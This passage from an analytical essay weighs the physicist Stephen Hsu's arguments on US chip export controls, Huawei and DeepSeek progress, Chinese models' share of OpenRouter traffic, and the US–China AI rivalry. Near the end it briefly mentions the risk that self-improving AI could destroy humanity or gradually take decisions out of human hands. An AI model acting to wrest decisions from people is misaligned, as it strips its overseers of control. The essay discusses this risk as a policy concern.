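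CSIS supports Hsu better when it argues that China needs enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up, whatever the national totals. China could probably already match the largest American training clusters, which then had about 100,000 chips, and possibly later ones of 300,000 to 500,000. But by 2030 a single leading model may need millions, and CSIS expects China's mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to fail at that scale. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes compute, which a single training cluster does not provide.

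Huawei has since moved faster than McGuire predicted. He expected its next big improvement, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei split it into two chips. According to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), the one meant for training is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. Huawei says each chip is about twice as powerful as its predecessor. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) adds that the company now has its own memory, which may ease the worst shortage, but that its chips still trail Nvidia's best.

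The new schedule barely changes McGuire's totals. If all four million Huawei chips in his high case for 2027 were twice as powerful, Huawei's total computing power would rise from about 2 per cent of Nvidia's to about 4 per cent. Peddie (2026) also noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

Hsu said in 2023 that the controls might hurt Chinese AI for a year or two, but he did not expect them to work after that. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in a technical paper that compute was still its main constraint. As Hsu often points out, Chinese labs have done a great deal with the chips they have, but his forecast about the shortage was wrong.

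### The rules since December 2025

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for export there. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. An even split among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would have given each company 750,000 chips, enough for a data centre larger than any then operating.

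Sales on that scale do not seem to have followed. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (October 2026), Huawei's Eric Xu says that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He has an interest in saying so, and Huawei concedes that figures for Nvidia are hard to collect. But if he is right, Nvidia cannot have sold close to three million H200s there unless Huawei's output was far above every public estimate. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect local firms to take nearly all the market. Both reports support Hsu's prediction that Chinese suppliers would win the customers America gave up. Neither shows that those customers are getting enough chips, since Huawei can take 90 per cent of a market that is still badly short of them.

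Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage abroad. Smugglers bring in some chips, though Sanders, an expert in The Cipher Brief, argues that the controls work despite smuggling and that chips with location checks could nearly end it. Renting was simpler, because the rules let Chinese firms use American chips in foreign data centres as long as they did not own them. Washington has been closing such gaps. In mid-2026 ChinaTalk described an emergency fix to a loophole for overseas subsidiaries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), describes a broader rule that has, since 19 November, required exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

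*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI labs, expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented American chips. The new rule may not go that far, and a company facing tighter controls has a motive to exaggerate the harm. Still, four years after the first controls, Moonshot apparently cannot replace those chips with Huawei's. That is hard to reconcile with Hsu's view that the controls have only helped China.

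### How much a few years are worth

Hsu's last premise was reasonable in November 2024. AGI had not arrived two years after the first controls, and if US officials had counted on it arriving by then, they were wrong. But the value of a lead depends on when it is largest. On McGuire's figures, the gap in new computing power keeps widening through 2027, and China may not have its own EUV machines until about 2030.

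Some forecasters now expect the crucial advances in those years. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If these forecasts are right, the controls will have deprived China of the most compute when it mattered most, and stronger Chinese toolmakers in the 2030s may come too late to change the outcome.

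Others expect advanced AI to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. On that timetable, China would have more than a decade to build its own lithography machines, and any help the controls gave Chinese suppliers would matter much more.

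Early AGI would not by itself refute Hsu's argument if rivals can copy each advance, as the Asia Society argues. The usual reply is that AI systems will design better successors with less and less human help, so a small lead in compute will grow into a large one in ability. Hsu said in 2026 that he expects this recursive self-improvement to happen, which makes it harder for him to dismiss a temporary American lead.

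## Chinese AI labs, and Hsu's place between hawks and doves

In *State of AI, Summer 2026*, recorded that July, Hsu (2026) assumed that Chinese labs have less compute than American ones. He attributed this partly to sanctions and partly to greater investment in American companies. He thinks the shortage has made Chinese labs economical, so their models cost much less to run and are only a little worse.

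Hsu had already heard something similar in August 2025, when he interviewed Zixuan Li in *The Global AI Race*. Li is a product director at Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. He said that Z.ai bought the chips it could afford and tried to improve its algorithms, while giants like Alibaba and ByteDance had plenty of money and were more likely to be limited by the chip shortage. He thought Huawei's chips were about 80 per cent as good as Nvidia's for running finished models but not ready for training new ones.

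DeepSeek has made real efficiency gains. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a unit of text, about a short word, by which model use is measured and priced). When handling a million tokens, it needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10 per cent as much memory to store the text. But these figures compare DeepSeek's model only with its own predecessor. The leading American labs keep their designs secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether their models are less efficient or simply more expensive.

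### What DeepSeek changed, and why Hsu thinks a model could have done it

Hsu's favourite example from V4 is manifold-constrained hyper-connections. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally each layer adds its output to a running total, so information from early layers reaches later ones directly. Hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers proposed in 2024, split the running total into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek used four streams, so a four-by-four matrix mixes them at each layer.

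The effects of these matrices multiply, so a slight amplification at each layer soon becomes enormous. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that signals grew by a factor of up to 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model, and that training became unstable after about 12,000 steps. They fixed this by allowing only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and averaging cannot amplify the signals. In practice they enforced the rule only approximately, but the largest amplification still fell to about 1.6.

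Hsu described the rule differently, saying that the *squares* of the entries in each row and column had to sum to 1. A physicist could easily make this mistake, since the matrices of quantum mechanics have that property, but his version would not prevent the instability. A four-by-four matrix with ½ in every position satisfies it, because each square is ¼ and four of them sum to 1. Yet if all four streams carry the same signal, that matrix doubles the signal at every layer, and twenty layers would multiply it by about a million.

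He was right about the result. The model trained stably and did better than one without hyper-connections, scoring 51.0 against 43.8 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Most of the gain came from ByteDance's original idea, which scored 48.9 without DeepSeek's constraint. The technique adds 6.7 per cent to training time, so it is more an example of ingenuity than of saving compute.

This kind of ingenuity interests Hsu because he thinks AI models are close to managing it themselves. AI already writes most of the code at the labs, but he doubts that code is what holds models back, because he has heard that the central training program may be only a few hundred lines long. He sees the bottlenecks as good training data and network design, where he thinks improvements of ten or a hundred times may be possible. DeepSeek's researchers combined ideas already in print (the procedure they used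 to enforce the constraint dates from 1967). A model that had read the same literature could propose other combinations, test each one in a small network and build the best into its successor, which would then be better at finding the next improvement. Hsu expects significant recursive self-improvement of this kind, possibly within a year or two.

The example also shows that the need for large-scale testing could slow recursive self-improvement. The instability of hyper-connections became serious as the models grew, so a system that tested designs only in small networks might have adopted one that later failed. Xie and colleagues trained models of three sizes and then ran further tests at large scale. Labs that automate this research will still need a great deal of compute to check the results, and American labs have far more of it. Hsu's best Chinese example is therefore also a reason to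 expect recursive self-improvement to favour the United States.

### Cheap tokens and trillion-dollar companies

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to almost any model, Chinese or Western. Hsu noticed that most of its recent growth had come from Chinese models, while use of American ones was roughly flat. He warned that token counts don't measure spending, since an American token might cost five or ten times as much as a Chinese one.

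Suppose, for illustration, that customers buy 100 tokens, 60 of them Chinese at $1 each and 40 American at $5 each. Chinese models account for $60 of the $260 spent, or 23 per cent. If the American tokens cost $10 each, the Chinese share falls to $60 of $460, or 13 per cent.

Usage has since moved further in the direction Hsu described. In the week to 22 November, six of the top nine models on OpenRouter were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The September figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) were 61 trillion and 22 trillion. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* put the Chinese share of tokens used by American companies on the platform at about 58 per cent in July, so the customers are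 not mainly Chinese firms avoiding American suppliers.

The table applies three invented price gaps to the invented 60 per cent and to the 85 per cent of tokens that Chinese models had in the November top nine.

| Price of an American token relative to a Chinese one | Chinese share of revenue at 60% of tokens | Chinese share of revenue at 85% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 23% | 54% |
| 10 times | 13% | 37% |
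| 50 times | 3% | 10% |

At Hsu's price gap, Chinese models would now earn between a third and a half of the money in the top nine. The real gap is probably wider, because four "Flash" models, a name labs give their smaller and cheaper versions, supplied 103 of the 111 trillion Chinese tokens. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese models took over more than half of its traffic. But the American models in the top nine may also be cheap, and another 80 trillion tokens went to models further down the list.

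OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars each, which depended on their sales continuing to grow fast. Hsu said that if Chinese models took much of that growth, OpenAI might be worth $300 billion, and investors who bought at a trillion would have paid about three times its value. He offered this as a possibility, and added that even $300 billion would be an astonishing achievement for such a young company.

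Investors have so far paid well over the price that Hsu thought might already be too high. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 19 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, and that it ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. The buyers had been able to see the OpenRouter figures for months, though one day's price can't establish what a company will earn over decades.

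They had good reason not to rely on those figures. OpenRouter charges a fee of roughly 5 per cent, so Asplund's estimate of $140 million in annual revenue implies that less than $3 billion a year passes through it. Anthropic's sales alone were running at about $9 billion a year by the end of 2025. Most large customers buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider, and Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter counts none of that traffic. Developers who use a platform for switching between models are also more likely than most to compare prices. The figures can also undercount Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

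Quality matters as well. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. In public tests of agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, they rated it level with GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and slightly below the closed American models. For a company whose programmers cost far more than its tokens, a slightly better model can be worth a much higher price. Yicai Global reports that American models still compete strongly for high-value work and that Chinese labs struggle to make money from their traffic.

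Still, cheap competitors can hurt an expensive company without earning much themselves. Li told Hsu that Z.ai might get only 5 or 10 per cent of the business done with its GLM models, because anyone can download them and sell access. Some of those sellers are American. Hsu had said earlier that senior people at OpenAI were worried about losing revenue to cheaper open models. He has a reasonable case that Chinese models will limit what American labs can charge for routine work, but he gave no calculation for the $300 billion, and it cannot be calculated from OpenRouter's data.

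### Fast follower or racer?

Hsu's *Letter from Shanghai* set off a dispute in November 2024 about whether China was trying to win an AI race. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist whom many AI researchers read, took the trip report as evidence that China was a fast follower, a country that quickly copies proven advances instead of paying to make them first. If so, much of the supposed arms race was America racing against itself, and America could slow down without China immediately overtaking it.

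Gwern (2024), in *The State of Chinese AI*, presented the wider argument in a deliberately extreme form, and admitted to knowing no Mandarin. Gwern argued that Chinese labs had scattered chips, timid investors and little appetite for risk, so they would keep matching Western models about six months late, even if Washington dropped the sanctions. Gwern gave readers three questions to ask later: after six months, where the result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from; after twelve, whether the best AI data centre was in China; and after eighteen, whether people were choosing a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better.

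Gwern did well on two of the three. The best data centres were still American in November 2025, and DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 supports Gwern on the last question. But in the spring of 2025, labs were rushing to imitate DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had built a reasoning model first, but DeepSeek explained how to train one and gave the model away. Gwern also expected no exciting new models or breakthroughs, but one Chinese lab invented hyper-connections and another made them workable. Gwern thought cheap Chinese models would find few uses, and OpenRouter's traffic is evidence against that.

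Hsu objected online to Gwern's reading of his trip, saying that government and industry in China plan together to stay at the frontier of AI. He added that Chinese leaders are less easily swayed by visionaries, and that China therefore has fewer people who expect either doom or a sudden technological leap.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A country can plan to stay near the frontier by following quickly, and leaders who do not expect a sudden leap have little reason to race towards one. Hsu and Gwern do disagree about how much the state organises and whether Chinese labs would overtake American ones if they could.

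On the first point, Hsu's guest gave him little support. Li told Hsu that the government did not bring Z.ai customers and that its help was not very solid, because the company had to earn its resources. He thought the government would protect DeepSeek, however, from having to make money. Li somewhat understated the help his company gets, since state-owned investors in Hangzhou and Zhuhai had put about 1.5 billion yuan into Z.ai earlier in 2025. But an investment by a city is very different from a national plan to reach AGI. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and making the country self-reliant in technologies such as chips. So Hsu is right that the state coordinates, but it does so most closely on hardware and adoption.

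Li's description of the work also sounds like Gwern's. Li said that training a model mostly means following standard procedures, reading papers, seeing what everyone else is doing and cleaning a lot of data, and that Z.ai had fewer people than Meta who could work out where the field was going next. Z.ai had shifted towards useful work when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 became popular, and towards reasoning after DeepSeek's success. When Hsu suggested that fewer people in China expect AGI soon, Li agreed. He said that AGI had no agreed definition, that it would have to act in the physical world, perhaps by controlling a robot hand, and that "it's not near for us". Li is a product manager at one company, but he deals with its researchers every day.

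Chinese researchers were just as cautious at a January 2026 meeting in Beijing that Bloomberg reported on. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, said that the gap with America might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years. Their companies were still ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive had said a few months earlier that the company's goal was superintelligence, and High Capacity's *Z.ai* (2026), a podcast interview with Li from that April, has a segment on "Life After IPO and Chasing AGI".

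Lin blamed a shortage of compute. He said American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. That makes Gwern's label accurate for 2026 but casts doubt on the explanation behind it. If Chinese labs follow because they are short of chips, they might start to race once they have enough, and it would be rash for America to count on their caution lasting.

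### Four questions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes an unusually clear case for the hawks. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, he argued that AI smarter than nearly all people would need millions of chips, and that keeping those chips from China could leave America and its allies alone in the lead. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought, even a temporary lead might become lasting. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, which slow down the labs that undercut its prices. On the dove side, Alvin Graylin, a former head of the electronics firm HTC's business in China, and the consultant Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* that same month that nobody can win an AI arms race between America and China.

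| | Amodei | Hsu | Graylin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is rivalry avoidable? | Not while China is authoritarian | No | Yes, the race is a choice |
| Is China close? | Months behind | Months behind, and much cheaper | Close enough that neither side can win outright |
| Should the US deny it chips? | Yes | No, because it doesn't work | No, because it feeds the race |
| Can the two cooperate? | Yes, once democracies are ahead | He hopes so | Yes, and they should start now |

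They disagree least about how close China is. In the same essay, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. Hsu said in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was "pretty close" to the best American models at programming. Both descriptions are consistent with a gap of some months. Amodei thinks those months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself, whereas Graylin expects competitors to keep erasing any lead.

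Hsu agrees with the hawks about rivalry and with the doves about chip controls, but he opposes the controls for different reasons than the doves do. Graylin would object to them even if they worked, because he thinks they push both countries into a dangerous contest. Hsu objects that they strengthen Chinese suppliers and that the officials behind them expected AGI too soon. Both objections are factual claims, and both have weakened since 2024, since Chinese labs remain short of compute and Hsu now thinks self-improving AI may be near. Someone who believes that the contest is unavoidable, that AI may soon speed up its own progress and that the controls hold China back already accepts most of the hawks' case. Hsu could still answer that the delay will be too short to matter, or that he wants to describe the contest rather than help either side win it. He has said that he tries to stick to description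 and avoid moral argument.

Hsu would still prefer that both countries gain. In 2023 he told TP Huang that they could have "a positive sum game" instead of the zero-sum or negative-sum one they were playing. Li went further in 2025, telling Hsu that AGI was "a human thing" and not a competition between America and China, and that people everywhere should work together on problems such as how models reason. He was open about Z.ai's interest in this, since sharing its models enlarges the market and Z.ai gets a share of it. American labs can already read exactly how DeepSeek stabilised hyper-connections and use the method for free, though they publish much less in return.

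Sharing model designs does not help control dangerous models, and may make controlling them harder. Hsu takes the danger seriously, and has been making a documentary, *Machine God*, partly to teach people in power about recursive self-improvement and the risk that AI could destroy humanity or gradually take decisions out of human hands. Graylin proposes joint research and international institutions, while Amodei proposes getting ahead first and bargaining from strength. Hsu expects the US and China to remain rivals while AI begins to improve itself, perhaps within two years, but he has not proposed an agreement between them on how to handle it.
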